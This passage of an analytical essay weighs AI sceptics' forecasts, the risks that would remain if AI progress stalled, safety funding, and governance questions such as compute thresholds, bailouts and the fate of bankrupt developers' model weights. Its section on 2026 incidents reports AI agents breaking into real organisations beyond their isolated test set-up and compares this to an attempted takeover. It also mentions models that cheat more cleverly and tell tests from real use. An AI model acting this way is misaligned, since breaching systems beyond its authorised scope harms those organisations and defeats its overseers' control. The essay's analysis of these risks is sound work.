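The best-known attempt at such an account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It argues that transformative effects will take decades because organisations adopt technology slowly. It offers a general worldview, so a reader who compares it with *AI 2027* is still comparing a description with a month-by-month story. The two camps have looked for agreement, and the AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* for 2025 lists a post on their common ground.

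### The invitation to write alternatives

Sceptics have had a financial incentive to write scenarios. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 on its *About Us* page for a high-quality alternative scenario, as well as $100 for finding an error in *AI 2027* and at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast. The team also offered to bet with anyone who disagreed.

Within weeks, the *AI 2027* team reported that many people had accepted its bets, but the scenario contest drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. Marcus helped in another way, by giving feedback on a draft of *AI 2027*.

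The terms of the offer may explain part of this. *AI 2027* took at least two and a half years of combined working time, and for the same amount of work the prize would pay about $1,000 per person-year, while a bet takes an afternoon. The page also names three texts that would have qualified, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, and all three are about powerful AI. A sceptic could reasonably have wondered whether a story about disappointing AI would qualify.

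Others have since published alternatives. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduces two scenarios that run to 2035, one built around AI tools and the other around defensive technology. It also offers $5,000 in prizes for comments on related forecasting questions. But both scenarios are hopeful, and no leading sceptic has yet answered the invitation with a well-known scenario.

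### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has the longest public record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. He worded most of them as "no earlier than" a given year, some as "by" a given year, and a few as "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

A NET ("no earlier than") prediction is a claim that something will not happen before a given date, which makes it easier to test than an ordinary critique. But "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never, so a cautious forecaster can be right often by choosing late dates. Only five of the 14 entries in Brooks's table on robotics and AI give a year by which something must happen. His correct predictions mean most where prominent people expected the event much sooner, as they did with driverless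 cars.

Brooks considers himself "a little too optimistic", mainly because robots improved more slowly than he had hoped. He had thought that by 2025 a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside a front door, but he saw nothing close. He also thinks he was too optimistic in predicting that people would be using a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks judged seven more predictions whose dates had not yet arrived. He was confident, for instance, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028, since Waymo was aiming for only ten major cities in 2026.

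Brooks's most successful AI prediction was that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, which became famous in 2023, as that next big thing. His timing was excellent, but language models are themselves deep learning, and he admits that he had no idea what the big thing would be.

Brooks also judges his own predictions. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By ordinary standards, Waymo already provides one. Brooks objects that the cars depend on remote staff, and he has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he ruled out but rely on hidden human help. His objection has some force. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's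 cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, sent staff a surge of requests for confirmation, and blocked junctions while they waited. Still, passengers get a ride with no driver, so a neutral judge would probably consider the prediction wrong.

In 2025 Brooks added forecasts for the decade to 2036 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. In one, he predicts that language models will need a lot of machinery to keep them "boxed in", and that companies will compete over that machinery. This fits the events of 2026 well, since OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. His accompanying remark that more training does not necessarily improve models has held up less well, because capabilities rose so much that year. His record on robots is a weak guide to his forecasts about language models, because only one entry in the 2018 table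 is about what a language system will be able to do.

### Marcus's predictions and bets

Marcus publishes predictions every year. In *Review of past predictions*, he made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the 17 predictions are that something will "continue", such as copyright lawsuits or invented answers. Such predictions are usually right over a single year. Others are too hedged to score. His suggestion that 2025 "could well be" the year AI valuations start to fall is compatible with any outcome.

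But some of Marcus's predictions contradicted confident people and were right. He wrote that agents would be "endlessly hyped" in 2025 but unreliable outside very narrow uses. Newport's *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes an agent that spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Newport also found no equivalent of coding agents for other kinds of work. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* independently marked one of Marcus's forecasts correct and several optimistic ones false, including Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so a sample like this favours sceptics.

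Marcus also admits he was "flat out wrong about investors" when he doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round. He made a similar mistake again when he predicted that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble. AI investment and US share prices both set records in 2026.

| Prediction | Made by | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI emerges between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks, 2018 | Right about the date, partly right about the content |
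| No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028 | Brooks, 2018 | Almost certainly right |
| No driverless taxi service with free choice of stops before 2032 | Brooks, 2018 | Wrong by ordinary standards, though Brooks disputes this |
| No AI system does more than four of ten set tasks by the end of 2025 | Marcus, for 2025 | Right, as Taylor agrees |
| Home robots are "all demo and very little product" | Marcus, for 2026 | Probably right, since Brooks had seen no convincing demonstration by mid-2026 |
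| AI becomes an issue in the US midterm elections | Marcus, for 2026 | Right |
| 2025 becomes known as the year of the peak bubble | Marcus, for 2026 | Wrong so far |
| OpenAI and Anthropic find it nearly impossible to go public | Zitron, 2025 | Wrong about Anthropic |

In this small sample, sceptics were better at predicting what products can do than what investors will pay for. Marcus would have avoided his clearest misses if he had followed Brooks's rule about staying within one's field.

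The ten tasks come from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%. Marcus needs to think his own chance is only above about 9%, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how confident he is.

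The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. For three of them, AI must produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. Brundage needs at least one of these three even if AI manages the other seven. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

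By December 2026, AI looked much closer to turning written proofs into a form a computer can check. The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also strengthen the case that AI had made a Nobel-calibre discovery, but it had a human co-author, and the judges would have to decide how much he contributed. Marcus remains the more likely winner, partly because the hardest tasks are so demanding. Many people would call AI a success long before it wrote a prize-winning novel.

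### Doctorow on what a bust leaves behind

The writer Cory Doctorow says more than most sceptics about what would follow an AI bust. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, a 2023 column for the magazine Locus, he distinguished bubbles that leave something useful behind from those that leave only losses, and asked which kind AI was. He later answered that it would leave behind cheap chips, many people skilled in applied statistics, and open models that run on ordinary computers and do modest jobs such as transcribing speech and describing images.

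The skills and the open models are the most convincing items because neither wears out. The chips would be a bargain for only a few years. The list also leaves out debts and idle power lines, and it has no dates, so nobody can check it before a bust happens. Even so, readers can use it to plan. A university, for example, could prepare to hire the engineers and buy the chips.

### What a sceptic's scenario would have to contain

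A scenario by a sceptic would have to start with the AI of late 2026, including agents that can complete a week's work on checkable tasks, rather than the chatbots of 2023. It would also need a cause and a date for the disappointment. Marcus would have to say when language models stop improving and what researchers try next, while Zitron would have to say which borrower defaults first and who lent it the money. Bender and Hanna could avoid the term "AI" and follow one hospital or court that bought a specific product.

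A sceptic writing a scenario would have to estimate how many people lose their jobs, or get them back when the agents fail. They would also have to specify who owns the data centres in 2030, who pays for their power lines, and which laws governments repeal because the dangers they were written for never arrived. A sceptic who cannot answer these questions could find a co-author who can, or write two branches with different answers.

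It would also need forecasts that can be wrong in either direction. For each of five fields, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the probabilities are right, about five of the ten should happen. If all ten happen, the forecaster was too sceptical, and if none do, too optimistic.

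METR's time horizon would make a good test of whether capabilities have plateaued. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month by about the middle of 2027. A sceptic could predict, with 80% confidence, that models will still be unable to do this at the end of 2028.

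## Safety questions when progress is slow

If AI capabilities stopped improving near their late-2026 level, the danger from AI that far surpasses people would be more distant, but several other risks would remain or grow. The Government Office for Science thinks that cyberattacks, misuse of AI in science, systems acting outside human control and people's dependence on AI could all cause significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability.

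| Risk | If capabilities stop | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI far more capable than people | Shrinks | Nobody knows how to build such a system |
| A lasting lead for one company or country | Shrinks | Rivals catch up |
| Agents going beyond their instructions | Stays for each agent, may grow overall | Containment improves, but more agents run |
| Cyberattacks | Grows at first, may fall later | Attackers get better models before defenders finish repairs |
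| Help with biological weapons | Grows | Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models |
| Dependence on AI | Grows | More people and companies use it |

### How fast today's abilities would spread

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index by an average of four months, or 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

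As yaroslavvb explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), these lags measure the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, and the best closed model may be well ahead by the time the open model gets there. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

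If the leaders stopped, the time to catch up would depend on the gap in points, *G*, and the number of points that open models gain each year, *r*:

months to catch up = 12 × *G* / *r*

If the followers are 8 points behind and improve at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, they would catch up in about seven months, or 14 months if a bust halved their pace. So if the leaders stopped at the end of 2026, anyone could download a model of similar general ability starting sometime between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. A technical limit wouldn't slow the followers until they reached it themselves. But the estimate assumes that somebody still gives away expensive models, which is less likely after a bust.

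The lag of open models in hacking ability is probably longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates it at four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the leading open model in AISI's test, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

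Low prices would help these abilities spread. AISI reports that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and users can often train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

### What defenders gain

Defenders now get a head start with each new model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave cybersecurity companies early access to Claude Mythos so they could repair the flaws it found in widely used software, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #163*. If capabilities stopped improving, defenders would get no more head starts, but attackers would also get no better models. The list of flaws that AI can find would grow only as people wrote new software.

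Suppose owners repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. If a better model exposes a new batch every four months, about 40% of each batch is still open when the next one arrives. If no better model comes, 20% of the last batch remains after seven months and 0.4% after two years. Defenders would also have less need to rush repairs. In November, the operators of several failed systems blamed the failures on AI traffic or hurried repairs rather than attacks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

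Some owners never repair their systems, so the real numbers would be worse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who points out that criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. The article also mentions that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, so open models are useful to defenders too. A stall would probably bring a bad year or so for cybersecurity, followed by an improvement.

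Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be patched like those in software. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Open models have since caught up with those models in general ability. It is unclear whether they have also caught up in biology, since AISI warns against applying its results to other fields.

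### The incidents of 2026

AI systems can already cause serious trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

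According to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents came from a faulty set-up and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. Calvin's criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

People disagree about what the Hugging Face attack means. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take full control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software need not be autonomous "to do terrible damage". On either reading, the danger would remain even if models stopped improving.

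These conditions were unusual because the developers had asked the agents to practise hacking. Ordinary office agents have less reason to break into anything. Developers would also get better at containing models of a kind they had known for years. But if each year containment halved the number of incidents per agent while the number of agents tripled, total incidents would still grow by half annually.

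### Who pays for safety research

Safety research gets its money from AI developers, philanthropists and governments, and a bust would affect each differently.

Developers would probably keep the safety work that helps them sell products, such as making agents follow instructions. Research on systems that do not exist yet is easier to cut. Companies without products are the most exposed to a downturn, and some of them put safety first. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies that raised a combined $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. One of the 29 is Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence.

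Philanthropic funding is small but pays for much of the independent safety work. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people direct all of this funding, which is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, METR received $71 million in new commitments over six months and declines money from AI developers but accepts free use of their models.

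Much of this money depends on the value of AI companies. A foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and leading funder of the field, holds up to 0.8% of Anthropic. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to US philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Outside scrutiny of AI companies therefore also depends partly on their share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents.

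Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, with Anthropic worth $380 billion. Assuming no dilution since then, the pledges would have been worth $128 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading. An 80% fall in the share price would cut that to $26 billion, still about six times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. The founders may spend much of it on other causes. Even so, a crash would mostly destroy money that safety groups are hoping for, and a smaller amount that they already rely on.

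Frontier developers could plausibly lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked a handful of people in the field about this possibility. One replied that Claude had put the chance at 10% and that their own guess would have been higher. Another thought the loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is reasonable for work on superintelligence, but not for work on hacking or biological weapons.

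The nearest precedent is the FTX Future Fund, which gave away the profits of a cryptocurrency exchange. It had committed about $160 million, some of it to AI safety, when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that they probably could not honour many of the grants.

An investment bust could leave a few public bodies, such as AISI and CAISI, doing most of the independent testing. Government money doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price, but a bust would also reduce tax revenue. "Slow Burn" assumes that safety research suffers when investors pull back, but no evidence shows that it would be cut first. Outside groups that rely on one grant after another are the most likely to suffer.

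### Whether commitments survive commercial pressure

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

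Anthropic had just raised funds at its $380 billion valuation, so competition seems a better explanation than a lack of money. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei replied to Calvin's criticisms with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety or security, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. His list and Calvin's can both be accurate, because a company may accept a known cost and still refuse an open-ended promise to stop while its rivals continue.

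In January, Amodei said that a filter that blocks help with biological weapons adds about 5% to the cost of running Anthropic's models, and he doubted that every company would pay for one unless the law required it (Weber and Renbarger, 2026, *Anthropic's Throwdown on AI Safety Almost Got Lost in a Crazy News Cycle*). That added cost would reduce a developer's margin from 50% to 47.5% if its revenue were twice its running costs, but would eliminate its profit if its revenue were only 5% above them. A price war after a bust would leave more companies with margins that thin.

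A capability plateau without a bust might have the opposite effect. If the next model were hardly better than the last, a company would lose little by testing it for another three months.

### Research that needs time and research that needs better models

Safety researchers struggle to keep up with AI. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, so by the end of a six-month study of one model, newer models can handle tasks about three times as long. If progress stalled, the study's results would stay relevant. Testing would benefit most, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests.

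Theoretical work also depends more on time than on larger models. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods of controlling AI fail completely. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun complains that job and funding incentives discourage such ambitious projects. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he was glad people had pursued the centre's work, but that research into models' inner workings had probably harmed the field by drawing people away from better projects. Extra years would help only if researchers chose good problems, and a shortage of jobs could make their choices more cautious.

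Plenty of practical safety work requires only existing models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on open-weight models. Among other projects, it suggests testing whether extra training can improve a model's defensive skills, such as detecting intrusions, more than its offensive ones.

Other questions would have to wait for more capable models. Christiano warns that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Researchers can study this now, but they can't observe whether a remedy would still work on a system that understood them better than they understood it. Attempts to have AI do safety research would also stop benefiting from better models. And if the next advance came from a different architecture, some knowledge of how transformers work would be useless.

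### Whether a stall would discredit the warnings

In *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, written around the end of 2025, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed to low returns, persistent invented answers and no surge in new products as signs that large language models (LLMs) might be a bubble. He argued that a bubble would mean LLMs were not a quick path to AGI. Companies that had promised AGI would lose their reputation, and people would dismiss warnings about AGI as sales talk. Funders, journalists and talented young people would then leave AI safety. The main benefit would be more time to prepare.

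Armstrong advised safety researchers to point to harm AI already does, to work with people who study AI ethics, and to explain why LLMs had fallen short. He also wanted them to criticise anyone who had misled the public.

Commenters on the post disputed Armstrong's evidence. One argued that scaling laws still held and that developers could train models with 100 to 400 times more compute by about 2031, or perhaps a third of that after a bust. Another noted that revenue had grown roughly 3.5-fold at OpenAI and ninefold at Anthropic in one year. Armstrong replied that each new model still failed on unfamiliar problems, and put the chance of continued improvement from scaling at perhaps 20%.

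Evidence from 2026 supports the commenters' view of capability. Armstrong's argument that a bubble points to the limits of LLMs is also weak. He accepts in the same post that AI could be "completely transformational" while its developers fail to profit, because competitors can run open models cheaply. By the same logic, LLMs could lead to AGI even if the investors who funded them were ruined.

His concern about reputation is more convincing, and the warnings now have more credibility to lose. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites a poll in which 64% of US voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many of them could feel deceived if no such threat emerged.

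Whether that would be fair depends on what each person predicted. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If progress stopped, nobody would have built such AI, so his estimate would be untested. But he also thinks much faster progress is likely within a year or two. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told WIRED that "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity". A stall that lasted until 2029 would count against both claims.

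A simple calculation shows how much a failed forecast should reduce trust in a forecaster. Suppose one expert gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2028 and another gives 5%. The first is then giving a 30% chance that it will not arrive by that date, and the second 95%. If it does not arrive, a listener who had trusted them equally should favour the second by about three to one on questions of timing. The delay would not be evidence about what such AI would do if somebody built it, although many people would treat it as if it were.

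A bust would also lead people to suspect that AI companies spread the warnings to attract investors, or called for a slowdown because they could not afford to keep building. Mowshowitz disputes this, arguing that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about existential risk and that some of the most worried have resigned. People who warn about AI could limit the damage to their credibility by stating separately when they expect powerful AI and how dangerous they think it would be.

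### Sudden progress after a lull

A lull could also end abruptly. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Developers keep their chips during the lull and add more.
2. The obstacle is a missing idea, not a physical limit.
3. Somebody finds the idea, and it works on existing chips.
4. Developers can apply it at full scale within months.
5. Safety teams have shrunk by then and governments have turned to other problems.

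If all five hold, the next advance will be faster than recent ones and will find the world less prepared.

The first premise depends on the kind of disappointment, because a bust leaves a much smaller reserve of unused compute than a plateau during which companies keep building. If compute for the largest training runs grew fivefold a year through a two-year plateau, 25 times as much would be available at the end. Effective compute has recently grown about 15-fold a year, so that increase would equal ln 25 / ln 15, or about 1.2 years of normal progress. This is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index. After a bust with four years of flat budgets, cheaper hardware would supply only 3.3 times as much compute, equal to about five months of normal progress.

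The second and third premises have a good precedent. In 2012, researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network, on two ordinary gaming chips, and it cut the best error rate in a major image-recognition contest from about 26% to 15%. The chips were already on sale, and the researchers used them better. But if power or data were the obstacle, a single idea might not be enough.

Developers can adopt a new method quickly. DeepSeek, for example, released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. But developers would still have to take chips away from paying customers, and a large training run lasts months, so outsiders would probably have some warning.

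The last premise is the least certain. According to polling that Mowshowitz cites, public concern about AI rose as much in one week of autumn 2026 as in the whole previous year. It could fall just as quickly. Laws and public testing bodies last longer than public concern, and governments could use a lull to strengthen them.

A bust might also leave fewer companies to watch. A commenter on Armstrong's post expects survivors such as Google to hire the failed companies' researchers and buy their almost-finished data centre sites. The next advance might then begin inside a single company, with no rival close enough to notice it.

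## Governance questions

Legislators wrote the main laws on advanced AI assuming that dangerous models are very large, and a stall would weaken that assumption. A bust would raise more urgent questions about who pays for failed companies and who gets their models.

### Rules tied to training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In California, any developer of a model above that threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic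 risks. New York has a similar revenue test and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

Compute is a convenient trigger because developers can calculate it before training a model, but they can only learn the model's abilities by testing it. However, reaching the same ability takes less compute every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will take only 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both thresholds. While the frontier advances, developers keep training larger models that cross the thresholds. In a stall, they might stop training larger models while smaller ones kept catching up with the old leaders.

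A bust would have a similar effect. A developer that used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for its last model and then cut its training budget by 90% would stay above the European threshold but drop below the American ones. If its revenue fell under $500 million, California would also no longer require it to publish a plan, even if it still ran the same models.

Some methods also make models more capable without adding much training compute. A model can reason for longer when it answers, or a developer can train a small model on a large one's output (distillation). The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

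The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds would fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied, in effect, that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely. A stall supports Hooker's view of fixed thresholds, but Heim and Koessler's approach can still work if regulators can also regulate models below the threshold. The European Commission can already do this by designating a model based on its test results or number of users. California's technology department can only recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature has to pass them.

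### Whether to rescue failing companies

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help the company finance its chips. She soon withdrew the word and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because the United States had at least five frontier developers and others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. But in late October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres, and to offer loans or guarantees to manufacturers that supply data centres.

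The dispute returned when shares fell in autumn 2026. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A month later the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, urged lawmakers to promise the industry "not one dollar more" (Common Dreams, *‘Not One Dollar’*). Horowitz also objected, from the right, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, warning that Republicans were drifting towards the "too big to fail" doctrine of 2008 and noting that Nvidia alone had guaranteed up to $118 billion of obligations.

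When President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, the former labour secretary Robert Reich responded that the company had "officially been deemed too big to fail" (Common Dreams, *‘Too Big to Fail’*, 2026). That applies the term loosely, since Nvidia was profitable and received no public money. Trump then said he was open to the government owning part of Nvidia, as it has owned 9.9% of Intel since 2025 (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026). Bessent advised against it (Charles, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*, 2026). A stake would give the public a share of any gains, but the government would lose money whenever it tightened controls on Nvidia's exports.

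Governments can also help AI companies in less visible ways. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They count as covert both a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November and a White House request of 12 November that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. In September, Bessent had said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Faster permits also help companies that need no rescue, so calling every favourable rule a bailout goes too far. The liability limits are more like a bailout, since they move the cost of an accident from the developer to its victims.

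A federal loan guarantee is valuable to a company even if it never pays out. If one let CoreWeave borrow $10 billion at the government's rate of about 5%, instead of the almost 18% that its bonds yielded in late November, the company would save $1.3 billion a year in interest and taxpayers would bear the risk of default.

The best case for a rescue is that a disorderly failure can cost the economy far more than preventing it, as Ben Bernanke, then head of the Federal Reserve, argued about banks in 2010. This argument is much weaker for protecting AI developers or data centre owners than for protecting the credit system, because a new owner can keep the chips running after the old shareholders have lost everything. The central bank can lend to solvent lenders without choosing which AI companies survive. Andrew Odlyzko, a historian of financial manias quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists,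 warns that even this kind of help would add to the national debt and mostly benefit the wealthy.

Bessent has made a different argument that a failing developer could use, calling US labs "our shield" against foreign AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026). If hospitals or defence agencies depended on a bankrupt developer's models, a government might reasonably pay to keep the models running for a few months. It could lend the money and require repayment before older debts, as the US government did when it financed General Motors through bankruptcy in 2009. That would protect users while leaving shareholders to take their losses.

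### Who gets a bankrupt developer's models and data

The closest precedent for what would happen to a failed AI company's user data is 23andMe, a genetic testing company that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the data of about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy allowed it to transfer the data in a sale. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki won with $305 million. More than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling the data without each customer's consent. The judge appointed an independent ombudsman to examine the privacy risks and approved the sale in June. The buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data, which about 1.9 million had already asked to do.

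The case went fairly well for customers, partly because the highest bidder happened to be willing to make those promises. US bankruptcy law requires an ombudsman only when the sale of personal data would conflict with the company's privacy policy. A chatbot company whose policy permits transfers could therefore sell years of conversations about health, work and relationships with less scrutiny. Customers can ask for their conversations to be deleted before a sale, but they cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from them.

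Model weights raise a harder problem because they can be copied. The administrator of a bankrupt AI company could sell the same weights to several buyers, which might earn creditors more and would preserve competition. However, each copy is another target for thieves, and a model that can hack into companies may be most valuable to people who would misuse it. The US government can block sales to foreign buyers on national security grounds, but it has no comparable general power to block sales to reckless domestic buyers.

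A company that buys a model's weights may not take on the seller's safety obligations. A company's voluntary promises do not bind a buyer of its assets. Anthropic, for example, has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so the promise could end if the company failed, which is when it would matter. California's law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a company that only bought one could argue that the law does not apply to it.

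In a 1986 environmental case about a bankrupt company's contaminated waste oil, the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon property in violation of state laws that protect the public from identified hazards. A court might treat dangerous model weights similarly, but only if a law already identified them as a hazard. Legislators could settle this in advance by making safety duties apply to whoever holds the weights. They could also require large developers to file a wind-down plan, as large banks must, naming who would secure the models and keep paying the security staff. Creditors would object that such conditions lower the sale price, but they can make up for that by charging more when they lend, and the public has no similar chance to negotiate.

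### Who pays for stranded power plants

A data centre may close before its utility has recovered the cost of the equipment built to supply it. Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on a plant and power lines for one data centre and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after five years, $2.5 billion remains unrecovered. Some utilities now require minimum payments. In Ohio, AEP makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. On similar terms, this data centre would owe another $595 million (seven years at 85% of $100 million), leaving other customers or the utility's investors to cover the other $1.9 billion.

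If the data centre's owner is bankrupt, the utility may not collect even the $595 million unless it demanded a deposit or a guarantee from a financially stronger company. Exit fees are therefore least reliable in a bust, which is when they are meant to help. Ari Peskoe of Harvard, quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks other customers could use new power plants if there is enough demand. That would reduce the loss, but a plant that opens during a slump may wait years for new customers.

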